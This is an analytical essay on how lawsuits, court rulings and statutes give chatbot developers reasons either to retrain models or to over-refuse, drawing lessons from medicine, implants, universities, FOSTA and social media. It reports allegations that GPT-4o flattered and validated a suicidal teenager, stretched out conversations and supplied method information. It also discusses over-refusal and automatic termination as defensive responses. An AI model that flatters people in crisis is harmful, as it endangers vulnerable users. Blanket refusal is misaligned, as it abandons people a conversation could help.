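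A small developer may ignore liability it could never pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this judgment-proof problem among companies that sell AI legal advice, many of them young and short of funds. A company with $3m in assets treats a $10m judgment and a $100m judgment alike, and the developer of a small companion app would do the same. If large developers respond to the suits by refusing emotional conversations, some of their users may move to small apps whose developers have little to lose in court.

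### What theory leaves to be measured

In theory, whether liability leads to better model behavior or over-refusal depends mostly on quantities that someone could try to measure. In the worked example, the developer's choice depended on how much revenue it lost by refusing, how often refusals led to suits, and how far better training reduced the remaining suits. Nobody has published any of these figures for a real chatbot. What courts and insurers can observe matters as much, because a developer has to pay for improvements to its model even if they can't see them and give it no credit.

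Expected damages may also be too small to change developers' behavior. A $20m payment would be a serious expense for a small developer but a minor one for a company the size of Google. The largest developers may be influenced more by the publicity of a trial, the attention of state attorneys general or the exposure of internal messages. The theory explains little about those pressures, which may not lead to the same response as damages would. A company worried about headlines fears shocking transcripts most, and it may accept any change that keeps another one from appearing.

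## What complaints, court rulings and statutes reward

Developers learn what courts might punish mainly from complaints, rulings and statutes. Complaints show which conduct the families' lawyers will attack and which changes would satisfy them, and rulings and statutes show which of those demands have legal force. The coordinated cases have produced no verdict, so most of these documents contain allegations or preliminary decisions. They give developers clearer reasons to add filters, age checks and warnings than to retrain their models, even though the families attribute the harm largely to the model's behavior.

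### What OpenAI's rules on self-harm required

Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed for the Raines that October, accuses OpenAI of loosening its written rule on self-harm. From July 2022, they allege, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse when users asked about self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI published the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It instructed the assistant to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". On February 12, 2025, two months before Adam Raine died, OpenAI allegedly moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

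The surviving documents support this sequence but not everything the family says about it. Fortune (2023) described the 2022 guidelines long before the lawsuit and reported that they required ChatGPT to decline requests for "inappropriate content". The passage the lawyers reproduce defines the self-harm category as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts. This is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the lawyers read into it. The definition covers a request for a story that glorifies suicide, but a teenager who writes that he wants to die has not requested such content. The wording does not establish how ChatGPT answered such messages in 2022 and 2023, but discovery might.

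OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) confirms the dates of the two later changes. The claim that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT with the 2024 text is more doubtful. OpenAI wrote at the start of its *Model Spec* (2024) that it intended the document as guidance for the researchers and data labelers who produce training examples, and that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form". If so, the text cannot have shaped the GPT-4o released five days later. But OpenAI added that parts of the text drew on documents it had already used in training, so the instruction to stay in the conversation may be older than the family supposes, which would do little to help OpenAI.

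The family is right that the February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the assistant that it "should never change or quit the conversation" about mental health. It also said that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm", and OpenAI ranked this prohibition above the advice about staying in the conversation. In its sample reply to someone who asks about methods, the assistant declines, gives the 988 number and offers to keep listening. The two instructions are compatible as written, although the family calls them contradictory. A person can refuse to describe a method and still keep talking, as crisis counselors do.

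One of the document's examples is directly relevant to the prediction of over-refusal. In it, OpenAI marked as a violation a reply to a suicidal user that opens with "I am not a therapist" and goes straight to the hotline number. So when Adam Raine died, OpenAI's written policy treated only referring a suicidal user to a crisis line as a bad answer.

The replies the family quotes would break the policy too. The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and told him he did not owe his parents survival. If it did, the model disobeyed OpenAI's rules, and the fault lies in the training that should have made it follow them. Restoring a sentence from 2022 would not obviously fix the model's disposition.

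The family's first *Complaint*, filed in August 2025, was closer to this view. It described the Model Spec as "designed to prevent the very harm" that killed their son. In October, their lawyers dropped that phrase and presented the document as a cause of his death. The later version is probably easier to argue before a jury, because lawyers can point to the text and date of a deleted rule but not of a disposition.

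### The orders the Raines request

Besides damages, the family wants injunctions, which are court orders telling OpenAI what to do. Most appear under the unfair competition claim, which a judge decides without a jury in California. The lawyers list eight orders in their final request and two more in the body of the pleading. Nine of the ten fit the four kinds of response.

| Kind of response | Orders the Raines request |
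|---|---|
| Changed dispositions | None |
| External guardrails | Automatic end to a conversation when self-harm or suicide methods come up; hard-coded refusals of questions about methods; reports to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts |
| Access restrictions | Mandatory age verification; parental consent and parental controls for minors |
| Warnings and paperwork | Prominent warnings about psychological dependency; no marketing to minors without safety disclosures; quarterly audits by an independent monitor; auditable records of where training data came from |

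The tenth order would make OpenAI delete models and data built from conversations with Adam and other minors that were obtained without proper safeguards. Deleting them would not make the next model any kinder or wiser. The audits could affect a model's dispositions if the monitor tested how it treats people in crisis, but the family does not specify what the monitor would measure.

Automatic termination is the order most likely to produce over-refusal. It would probably end a conversation with a parent who asks how to make a home safer for a suicidal child. In the body of the complaint, the lawyers ask for something broader still, termination "for self-harm content". The Raines want this because they believe their son would have been safer if ChatGPT had stopped. They also cite a group of clinicians who wrote to OpenAI in September 2025, recommending that ChatGPT answer any suicidal statement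 by saying that it is not human, that it cannot provide the support the person needs, and that the person should contact someone they trust or 988.

Another part of the unfair competition claim discourages good conversation more directly. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT practiced psychology without a license by using "open-ended prompting and clinical empathy" to change Adam's feelings in ways that made him worse. But a chatbot that used the same methods well would seem open to the same charge, so a company lawyer would have reason to treat a sympathetic follow-up question as a risk.

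### What the family alleges about the model

The same pleading describes at length faults that the requested orders would leave in place. The Raines allege that GPT-4o flattered and validated their son even when he was in crisis, used the language of human sympathy with him, and favored replies that kept him talking. They also allege that it built a detailed picture of him through a memory feature that was on by default. According to the pleading, his use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. The lawyers quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous".

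The complaint also alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to the day before a Google event and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. The most specific evidence comes from the system card for GPT-5, a report that OpenAI published with that model. In it, GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm test that used single prompts and 73.5 percent when the test ran over several turns of conversation. The family's lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts. If a jury found OpenAI careless on that basis, developers would have a strong reason to run the long, difficult tests that deeper alignment requires.

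But the lawyers treat these faults as secondary. They call OpenAI's talk of safeguards weakening in long conversations a "distraction" from the deleted rule. They dismiss its parental controls and expert council as cosmetic because it has not restored the rule. They argue that OpenAI should have used a safer design, the hard refusal, and point out that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books.

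### OpenAI's defense

In its defense, OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to both "crisis resources and trusted individuals" (Insurance Journal, 2025). It also says Adam Raine told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Decoder reports that OpenAI's lawyers accuse him of disguising his intentions to get past the warnings. PC Gamer quotes a passage that attributes the harm to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use" of the product, and notes that OpenAI relies on its terms of use.

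If the 100 referrals persuade a jury that OpenAI acted reasonably, any developer could defend itself in court by counting its hotline messages, whatever its model said between them. The misuse argument would take even less effort, because a developer would only need a clause in its terms of use. If both arguments fail, developers will learn that a crisis redirect does not excuse a harmful conversation around it. The Raines go further in their failure-to-warn claim, arguing that the hotline messages gave "a false impression of safety" while ChatGPT kept engaging with a suicidal user. On that theory, a redirect could even add to a developer's liability.

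However, a defeat for OpenAI would not necessarily reward better dispositions. The family is asking the jury to find that ChatGPT should have ended the conversation. A company that lost on those terms could train its model either to respond better after the referral or to say nothing more. Ending the conversation costs less to build and matches the orders the family seeks.

The result may also be unclear. California juries can divide responsibility between the parties, so a jury might treat the referrals as a partial defense and reduce the award. OpenAI might also win because the jury attributes the death to an illness that began years earlier, in which case the verdict would not show how much legal protection a hotline message gives. A settlement would not answer that question either.

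### Defects in the app and ideas within it

The most detailed ruling on what counts as a defect is the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in the *Garcia* case. Judge Conway allowed product claims over faults in the app's design, but not over "ideas or expressions within the app". Courts have long declined to treat words and ideas as products, and families who blamed violence on video games or the Dungeons & Dragons books lost for that reason. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a man struck by a Lyft driver sued over the driver's app. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned its design, not the information it carried.

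Conway then divided Garcia's allegations into content and design. The content allegations concerned the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The design allegations concerned the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms that the company had programmed into its characters. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", so the product claims could proceed.

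A developer could fix three of those four defects without changing the model. The fourth, the mannerisms, comes from tendencies of the model or of the instructions it runs on. Garcia alleged that the characters stuttered, wrote sounds such as "Uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. In the part of the ruling about Google, Conway also accepted "the anthropomorphic nature of the LLM [large language model] integrated into Character A.I." as an adequate allegation of a defect. The defect claims she allowed therefore cover at least one disposition of the model.

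Whether flattery counts as a design defect is harder to predict. A plaintiff can argue that sycophancy is a general tendency, since a sycophantic model agrees with a user about a poem, a divorce or a wish to die. The fault then doesn't depend on any particular idea and looks like a matter of design. The developer can reply that the user was hurt by what the model wrote, that a jury can detect sycophancy only by reading the model's sentences, and that the model's habit of agreeing determines which ideas it expresses. Conway did not have to choose between these arguments because, at that stage, she needed only some allegations of defective design.

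Conway's treatment of free speech complicates the point. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media moderation, which contrasted an algorithm that carries out its owner's choice to exclude a message with an AI tool that determines on its own what is hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the AI tool's, so she was not ready to call it speech. By the same logic, a developer that deliberately shapes what its model conveys has a better claim to First Amendment protection.

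FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) takes up that argument and contends that developers train and fine-tune models through "indisputably expressive decisions". If an appeals court agreed, the training choices that matter most for deeper alignment could become the hardest to challenge with a tort claim, while plaintiffs could still sue over a missing age check. *Garcia* settled before any appeals court considered this. Eric Goldman warned on his blog that intermediate wins like Garcia's may offer plaintiffs "false hope" about how such cases end.

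Judge Seeborg's April 2026 ruling in the murder-suicide suit did not reach the merits, so it does not favor any kind of safeguard. OpenAI may now get two answers to the same design questions, one from a federal court and one from a state court.

### Proving that a safer design existed

The Raines plead both of California's tests for a design defect, one based on consumer expectations and the other on risks and benefits. The state Supreme Court set out the risk-benefit test in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under it, the jury weighs how serious and how likely the danger was against the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and that design's drawbacks for the product and its users. Once the family shows that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

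Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, a stricter rule set out in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. California does not strictly require one, but a family that cannot describe a safer chatbot will have trouble when the jury considers feasibility and cost.

A filter is a convenient alternative design for plaintiffs to propose because it already exists. The family alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that nothing happened as a result. An expert can run the saved messages through that software and show the jury each point at which it could have stopped the conversation.

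An expert who proposes better training has a much harder job. Only OpenAI has the data and computing power to produce a retrained GPT-4o. Even with such a model, the expert would have to show how it would have behaved over months of conversation. Once one of its replies differed from the original, Adam's next message might have differed too, and the expert could no longer rely on the real transcript.

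The same logs also show the weakness of filters. According to the family, the moderation software gave the last photograph Adam sent a self-harm score of 0 percent, although his earlier messages had made the danger plain. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations instead of single messages. That would be a better filter, but OpenAI would still have to decide what should happen when it flagged a conversation.

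Plaintiffs could point to a newer model instead of building their own. If GPT-5 or a successor does much better than GPT-4o on the same long conversations, that is good evidence that safer training was feasible, although the family would still have to show that it was feasible in 2024. The risk-benefit test also counts drawbacks for users, so OpenAI could respond to the family's preferred design, automatic termination, with evidence that it abandons people whom a conversation would have helped. Courts can therefore weigh the harms of over-refusal, but a developer can make this argument only if it has measured how its model affects people in distress.

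### Warnings

A failure-to-warn claim is about missing warnings, which a company can add without changing its model. The Raines argue that OpenAI should have set clear age restrictions, disclosed the risk of dependency, warned users against substituting ChatGPT for human relationships and told parents how to monitor its use. A disclaimer and a help page would meet most of these demands.

Under Florida law as Conway described it, a warning protects a company when the plaintiff did not read it or already knew the danger, because the plaintiff then cannot show that the warning's shortcomings caused the injury. Garcia's claim survived because she alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known its risks. Conway did not require her to show a history of heeding warnings.

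A warning gives less protection against a design claim, because under the *Restatement* a company that could reasonably have designed a danger out of its product generally cannot rely on a warning instead. The Raines also argue that OpenAI should have told families and regulators that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. A duty to disclose such results would do more than a disclaimer, because parents and journalists could compare how models behave, and developers might then compete on behavior.

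### Repairs and research as evidence

Evidence rules affect the legal risk a developer takes by improving its model after a death. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect, though the plaintiff may use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that. California has a similar rule for negligence, but the state Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not cover strict liability. In the coordinated proceeding, plaintiffs could use improvements in GPT-4o's successor as evidence on the strict liability claims if the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

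The *Ault* court doubted that admitting repairs as evidence would discourage them, because a mass producer that leaves a defect in place invites many more suits. That reasoning fits a company with dozens of cases pending. But the company may still choose a worse repair, because a parental control looks like a new feature, while a retrained model with its score published beside the old model's looks like an admission of fault. The Raines attack even the mild repairs, treating OpenAI's parental controls as evidence that it cares mainly about public perception.

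Companies generally get less legal protection for the research that leads to a repair than for the repair itself. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. The family's lawyers quote this as an admission that OpenAI knew of the flaw and kept selling the product. They use scores from the GPT-5 system card the same way, though OpenAI published those scores voluntarily and could have avoided this by keeping them private.

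Google's position in *Garcia* shows the effect most clearly. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, a claim that requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. Conway noted that ignoring warning signs would not be enough. But Garcia alleged that Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the Google model that she says Character.AI grew out of. Conway held that their reports could support an inference of actual knowledge. Google would have had a stronger argument for dismissal if those employees had not studied the dangers. Plaintiffs' lawyers have since put more emphasis on companies' internal research. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* lists a July 2026 suit for Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, under a headline accusing OpenAI of ignoring "internal research".

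Not knowing about a danger only partly protects a company. Negligence covers dangers the company should have known about, and California's strict duty to warn covers dangers that were knowable. The Raines, for example, accuse OpenAI of testing too little. Research poses the greatest legal risk to a developer where liability or damages depend on what it actually knew, as with aiding and abetting or with punitive damages, for which the family alleges "conscious disregard" of safety. Research that finds a fault helps a company before a jury if the company trains the fault out, and hurts it most if the company releases the model anyway. An executive who expects to release on schedule may therefore prefer not to look for faults.

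A developer's published reasons can hurt it as well. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27 (OpenAI, 2025), dated two months after the Raines sued, still included the aim of protecting the company from legal harm. A plaintiff's lawyer could read that line to a jury and argue that any given safeguard was meant to protect the company.

### California's SB 243 and New York's rules

Legislators have moved faster than the courts. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. To offer one, an operator must maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and publish the protocol's details. The protocol must include a message that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users it knows to be minors, the operator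 must disclose that the chatbot is artificial, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. OpenAI cites the same kind of number in *Raine*, and this one has the same weakness. A chatbot that refers one desperate person 100 times adds as much to the count as one that refers 100 people once. The statute has no measure of what the chatbot writes after a referral and no rule against flattery. A developer could meet the duty to prevent harmful content through better training, but outsiders can check only the messages and published protocols that the law requires.

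Critics of such laws, including Miers and Yeh, fear that developers will retreat from these conversations, but only part of SB 243 might encourage that. The law requires the referral once a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and does not require the operator to end the conversation. However, operators must also describe in their reports their protocols to "prohibit" chatbot responses about suicidal ideation, and a cautious lawyer could read that as a preference for silence.

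SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and it leaves their other legal claims intact. A developer that sends the required messages can therefore still face a suit like the Raines'.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, along with regular reminders that the companion is not human. The state attorney general enforces it. A version of a separate New York proposal, Senate Bill 5668, would have required operators of companion chatbots to block users for at least 24 hours if they expressed thoughts of self-harm, and to display a crisis contact. That version would have mandated the withdrawal that critics fear companies will choose for themselves.

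### The remedies that plaintiffs' lawyers propose

Tech Justice Law, which helped file the original Raine complaint, has since developed a broader set of remedies with researchers at Georgetown University and the University of Southern California. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 past remedies, from tobacco settlements to Federal Trade Commission privacy orders. They conclude that damages alone are unlikely to make products much safer, especially when a company can easily absorb the cost, and that courts should combine them with orders about conduct.

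Their proposals come closer to addressing a chatbot's dispositions than the Raines' list does. They want courts to ban the specific unsafe features that caused the harm in each case, such as replies that use emotional manipulation to prolong a conversation, and designs that mimic people or increase sycophancy, even when the sycophancy arises "unintentionally through system training decisions". Minors would by default get a version without human-mimicking features, and courts could limit what a chatbot remembers within and between sessions. They do not recommend automatic termination of conversations, hotline messages, or remedies that depend mainly on users' consent, because people tire of consent prompts and click through them. They also do not generally recommend employee training, which has no record of improving design.

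A court can check whether a company has removed a button, but to enforce a ban on sycophancy it needs a way to measure how much remains. Chapman and colleagues propose independent audits of the company and regular measurement of the harms in the case. The methods include surveys run by outsiders and experiments that keep some users on an unchanged version of the product for comparison. These could show whether a new model treats people differently, if the court order names the right thing to measure. An order to reduce the number of conversations about suicide, for example, would reward a model that refuses to have them.

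There are precedents for orders of this kind, though most concern simpler features. Chapman and colleagues cite settlements that required Honda and General Motors to change their cars, Epic Games to turn off voice and text chat for children by default, and Meta to change an algorithm. Government agencies brought several of these cases. A family that wins at trial on negligence or product liability alone normally receives only money. Orders about training are therefore more likely to come from the state attorneys general, the unfair competition claims, or a family that insists on them when it settles. The families who settled with Character Technologies and Google may have done so, but the terms are not public.

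## How other fields responded to liability

The coordinated proceeding has not reached a verdict, so the chatbot cases cannot yet show how a developer behaves after losing in court. Doctors, chemical companies, universities and websites have faced the threat of lawsuits for much longer. In several of these fields, a court or legislature changed the risk of being sued for some people but not others, which let researchers compare the two groups. They sometimes found better care, but it was not the usual response.

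### Malpractice suits and defensive medicine

Defensive medicine is care that a doctor gives or withholds mainly to avoid a lawsuit. A doctor may order a scan the patient hardly needs, or turn away a patient whose operation could go wrong. Chatbot over-refusal resembles turning the patient away, but economists have mostly measured unnecessary care.

In the 1980s many US states limited malpractice liability, for example by capping the damages a patient could collect. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined the records of all elderly patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Reforms that directly reduced doctors' liability cut medical spending by 5 to 9 percent without substantially changing deaths or complications. Some of the earlier spending seems to have protected doctors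 without doing much for patients.

That study covers one group of patients, and the states chose whether to pass reforms, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. Kessler and McClellan later found, in *Medical Liability, Managed Care, and Defensive Medicine* (2000), that for milder heart disease the reforms saved less where many people belonged to managed care plans, which limit what doctors spend. Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman doubt that the reforms saved money at all. In the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine, Revisited*, they found no drop in Medicare spending after the caps of the 1980s. After a later wave of caps, between 2002 and 2005, spending on doctors' services rose by about 4 percent. One explanation they consider is that doctors who are less afraid of being sued accept riskier patients and perform riskier procedures,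 which raises spending.

Military medicine allows a cleaner comparison. Active-duty service members could not sue over treatment at a military hospital, but their relatives could sue over their own treatment there, and anyone could sue a civilian hospital. When the military closed base hospitals, some patients gained the right to sue because they had to move to civilian care. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from suits reduced inpatient spending by 5 percent, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that much of the difference came from fewer diagnostic tests.

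A doctor who fears lawsuits provides more care, because patients can sue as readily over too little care as over the wrong care, and because tests bring in money. A chatbot developer has neither reason to continue a conversation with someone in despair, so the same fear could lead it to do less.

In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether patients do better where doctors face more pressure from malpractice suits. They found no association between that pressure and avoidable hospital admissions or readmissions. Of 12 studies that used other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction, seven found no association and five found one in some of their analyses. They concluded that greater liability, "at least in its current form", was not associated with better care.

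*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, a 2020 JAMA editorial, objected that a review in the same issue had pooled subtle changes in state law with other measures of legal risk, such as claims and insurance premiums, and so may have hidden real effects. It added that doctors often misunderstand the law and respond little to actual differences in their exposure. A developer with dozens of pending suits and a large legal department probably follows the law much more closely than a busy surgeon, so the weak results for doctors may understate how strongly developers will react to liability.

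More encouraging evidence comes from changes to the standard of care for doctors. American courts traditionally compared a doctor with others practicing in the same area, so doctors could avoid liability for poor care if it was common locally. Many states later adopted a national standard. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, studied these changes using hospital records and clinically validated measures of quality. Treatment appeared to improve where the new standard required more of doctors than before. They found no evidence that it deteriorated where the new standard required less, or where states capped damages. In an earlier version of the paper, Frakes and Jena argued that researchers had drawn limited conclusions because they had mostly studied caps, which limit the damages for negligence without changing what counts as negligence.

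If juries compare each chatbot developer with the rest of the industry, and the whole industry only gives suicidal users a hotline number, a developer that does the same has taken reasonable care. Larger damages would not change that. A standard based on how well a model responds to a suicidal user could change developers' behavior even if the awards were modest.

Anesthesiology is a common example of liability leading to better care. In the early 1980s anesthesiologists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine. In 1986 their professional society adopted standards for monitoring patients during surgery and began to study insurers' files on old claims, which showed that undetected breathing problems had caused many of the deaths. Injuries and premiums later fell. Better monitors came into use in the same years and deserve part of the credit, but the lawsuits gave the profession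 a strong reason to act and evidence of what was going wrong.

### Implants and the companies that supplied them

Some lawsuits over medical implants targeted companies that had only supplied materials. A small firm called Vitek made jaw implants with Teflon from the chemical company DuPont, and the implants failed in many patients. When Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all of these cases but spent millions of dollars a year defending them, although the Teflon in each implant cost only a few cents. Suits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' concerns. In the early 1990s, DuPont and other large chemical companies restricted or stopped sales of their materials for permanent implants.

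*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines how this sudden rise in the suppliers' legal risk affected invention by comparing changes in patenting for medical implants and other medical technologies over the same years. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the patenting of new polymers did not change significantly. The suppliers kept inventing materials, and most of the harm fell on the implant makers, who needed those materials and had few other sources.

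Patents are only a proxy for what patients lost, because some of the missing implants might have helped people and others might have failed as Vitek's did.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets companies that only supply materials leave implant suits early unless their material failed to meet the agreed specifications. The Act's effect is harder to isolate than that of the original shock because it applied to the whole country at once, several years after implant makers had begun looking for other suppliers. A later recovery in patenting could come from either the Act or the new suppliers.

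Later work studies implant and device makers. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading device companies with the companies' new products. They found that after a wave of suits over one category of device, both the sued companies and their competitors introduced fewer new products in that category. New products did not decline in other categories, and patenting did not slow. If AI developers behave the same way, the suits against OpenAI will also affect how Google and Anthropic handle conversations about suicide, and companies may keep researching better responses but delay releasing them.

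A developer of a general-purpose model resembles DuPont in some ways. Small companies rent its model to build counseling and companionship apps, which bring in a small share of its revenue. If families can sue the developer over a death that involves one of these apps, it may forbid that use of its model. But the developer could instead improve the model, whereas DuPont could not have made Vitek's implant safe by improving the Teflon.

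### Universities and suicidal students

The closest human parallel to a chatbot refusing a distressed user is a university sending a suicidal student home. Staff who stay involved risk blame if the student dies, but if they remove the student, any later death would happen elsewhere and the university can say it put safety first.

Elizabeth Shin, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), died in April 2000. Psychiatrists, a dean and the head of her dormitory had known for months that she was in danger, and her parents sued. In June 2005 a Massachusetts trial judge dismissed the claims against MIT but allowed negligence claims against several of the psychiatrists and administrators to go to trial. The parties settled in 2006, and her parents said they had come to understand that her death was probably an accident. *Shin v. MIT* worried other universities because the people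 facing trial had known about Shin's situation and tried to help her.

Jordan Nott, a second-year student at George Washington University, sought hospital treatment for depression and suicidal thoughts in October 2004. He had not attempted suicide. Within days the university barred him from his dormitory, accused him of violating its conduct code and warned that the police could arrest him if he returned to campus. He withdrew and in 2005 sued for disability discrimination. *Nott v. George Washington University* also ended in a confidential settlement, and the university revised its policy.

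Other students had experiences like Nott's. Hunter College in New York locked a student out of her dormitory after a suicide attempt, and in 2006 it agreed to pay her $65,000 and drop the policy behind the removal. Students later brought class actions against Stanford and Yale, alleging that the universities had pressured people with mental health problems to take leave. Stanford settled in 2019 and Yale in 2023, and both changed their leave rules.

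It is harder to show that fear of lawsuits caused the removals. George Washington removed Nott eight months before the *Shin* ruling, so the ruling cannot explain its decision. But Shin's parents had sued in 2002, and that year a federal judge in Virginia allowed a similar claim against Ferrum College to proceed. Universities also had other reasons to act, including concern for roommates and a belief that the student would be safer at home. The evidence consists of individual cases and written policies, with no count of removals before and after the legal risk changed, so it cannot show how common defensive removal was. It does show that universities sometimes removed suicidal students, including some who had asked for help, and anyone who knew what had happened to Nott had a reason to hide suicidal thoughts from the university.

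The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court drew a clearer line in *Nguyen v. MIT* (2018). Han Nguyen, a 25-year-old graduate student, died by suicide in 2009, moments after a professor called to criticize his conduct in a summer research job. The court ruled unanimously for MIT. According to Goodwin (2018), the law firm that represented the defendants, the court held that people generally have no duty to prevent another person's suicide, but that a university does in "limited circumstances." The main one is "actual knowledge of a student's suicide attempt" during enrollment, as quoted in Mondaq's *Massachusetts High Court Provides Guidance on Responding to Suicidal Students*. Knowledge of an attempt shortly before enrollment, or of a stated plan or intention to die, also creates the duty, but knowledge of suicidal thoughts without a plan does not.

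The university must then take reasonable measures, which can mean following its suicide prevention protocol if it has one. Otherwise, staff should help the student get clinical care and, if the student refuses, notify the student's emergency contact. The court did not require the university to remove anyone. By limiting the duty to known attempts and stated plans, it gave administrators less reason to send a student home at the first sign of unhappiness.

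The *Nguyen* rule still has weaknesses as an incentive. Because the duty depends on actual knowledge, a university has some reason not to ask whether students are suicidal. It can also prove that it had a protocol more easily than it can prove attentive care. Troutman's *Dissecting the Massachusetts Ruling Recognizing a Duty for Higher Education Institutions*, another law firm's commentary, advised institutions everywhere to review their policies, although it was unclear whether other states would follow Massachusetts.

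If applied to chatbots, the rule for universities would cover many of the alleged conversations, because the users had stated their intentions outright. It would also require more than a crisis redirect, since a university that knows of a student's plan has to do more than give the student a phone number. But a university knows who its students are and usually has an emergency contact, while a chatbot company may have only an email address.

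### Websites after FOSTA

In March 2018 Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), and the president signed it in April. The law removed part of the protection websites had under Section 230, so that victims and state prosecutors could pursue sites that facilitated sex trafficking. It also created a federal crime of running a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 25 years in prison in aggravated cases.

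Companies reacted to FOSTA, the US law on online sex trafficking, before anyone had used it. Craigslist closed its US personals section in March 2018, within days of the Senate vote, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums about sex work the same week. Craigslist's personals had carried ordinary dating ads, and most of the people who used them had nothing to do with trafficking or prostitution. The ads were free, so Craigslist lost very little revenue by closing the section.

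Three years later, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that many people who ran platforms in the commercial sex market had moved them overseas. Federal prosecutors had used the new law once, partly because it was new and partly because older laws had worked well. The GAO also found, as quoted in The New Republic, that the moves abroad, complex payment systems and the growing use of social media had made it harder to gather evidence against such platforms.

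The GAO attributed the moves abroad to both FOSTA and the seizure of Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements. Federal authorities seized Backpage a few days before the president signed the law. Gretta Goodwin, a GAO director, also told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that after only three years it might be premature to call the law useless to prosecutors.

*FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), an article in the Columbia Human Rights Law Review, reports that few people sued platforms for trafficking even after FOSTA removed the platforms' immunity, and concludes that the law's practical consequences far exceeded its legal ones. Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* says studies suggest that the law probably put sex workers at greater risk, because they lost the sites they had used to find clients and communicate, and some had to work on the street. Much of this evidence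 comes from interviews and surveys of volunteers, which cannot measure how much the danger rose across all sex workers. In 2023 a federal appeals court read the crime FOSTA created narrowly, but Craigslist did not bring its personals back.

FOSTA shows that the threat of liability can be enough to make a company withdraw, but the chatbot suits will probably have a smaller effect. Website executives feared prison as well as damages, and Craigslist had no practical way to tell which advertisements concealed trafficking. A developer sued over a death risks money and bad publicity, and it can read its own model's replies.

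### Social media verdicts and the Meta settlement

The social media cases are the most recent, and several of the lawyers in the chatbot suits worked on them first. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay the state $375m for misleading the public about the dangers its platforms posed to children. The sum was based on the state's maximum fine of $5,000 per violation, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who had used their services since childhood, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). She had argued that the companies designed the services to be addictive, and the jury awarded her $6m. In June the trial judge refused to overturn that verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects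 Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and the companies appealed.

In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567m for treatment and prevention programs and to change its platforms within the state. Later that month, in the second week of a federal trial, Meta settled with 51 state and territorial attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, most of which apply to users under 18. The table groups the changes by what they alter.

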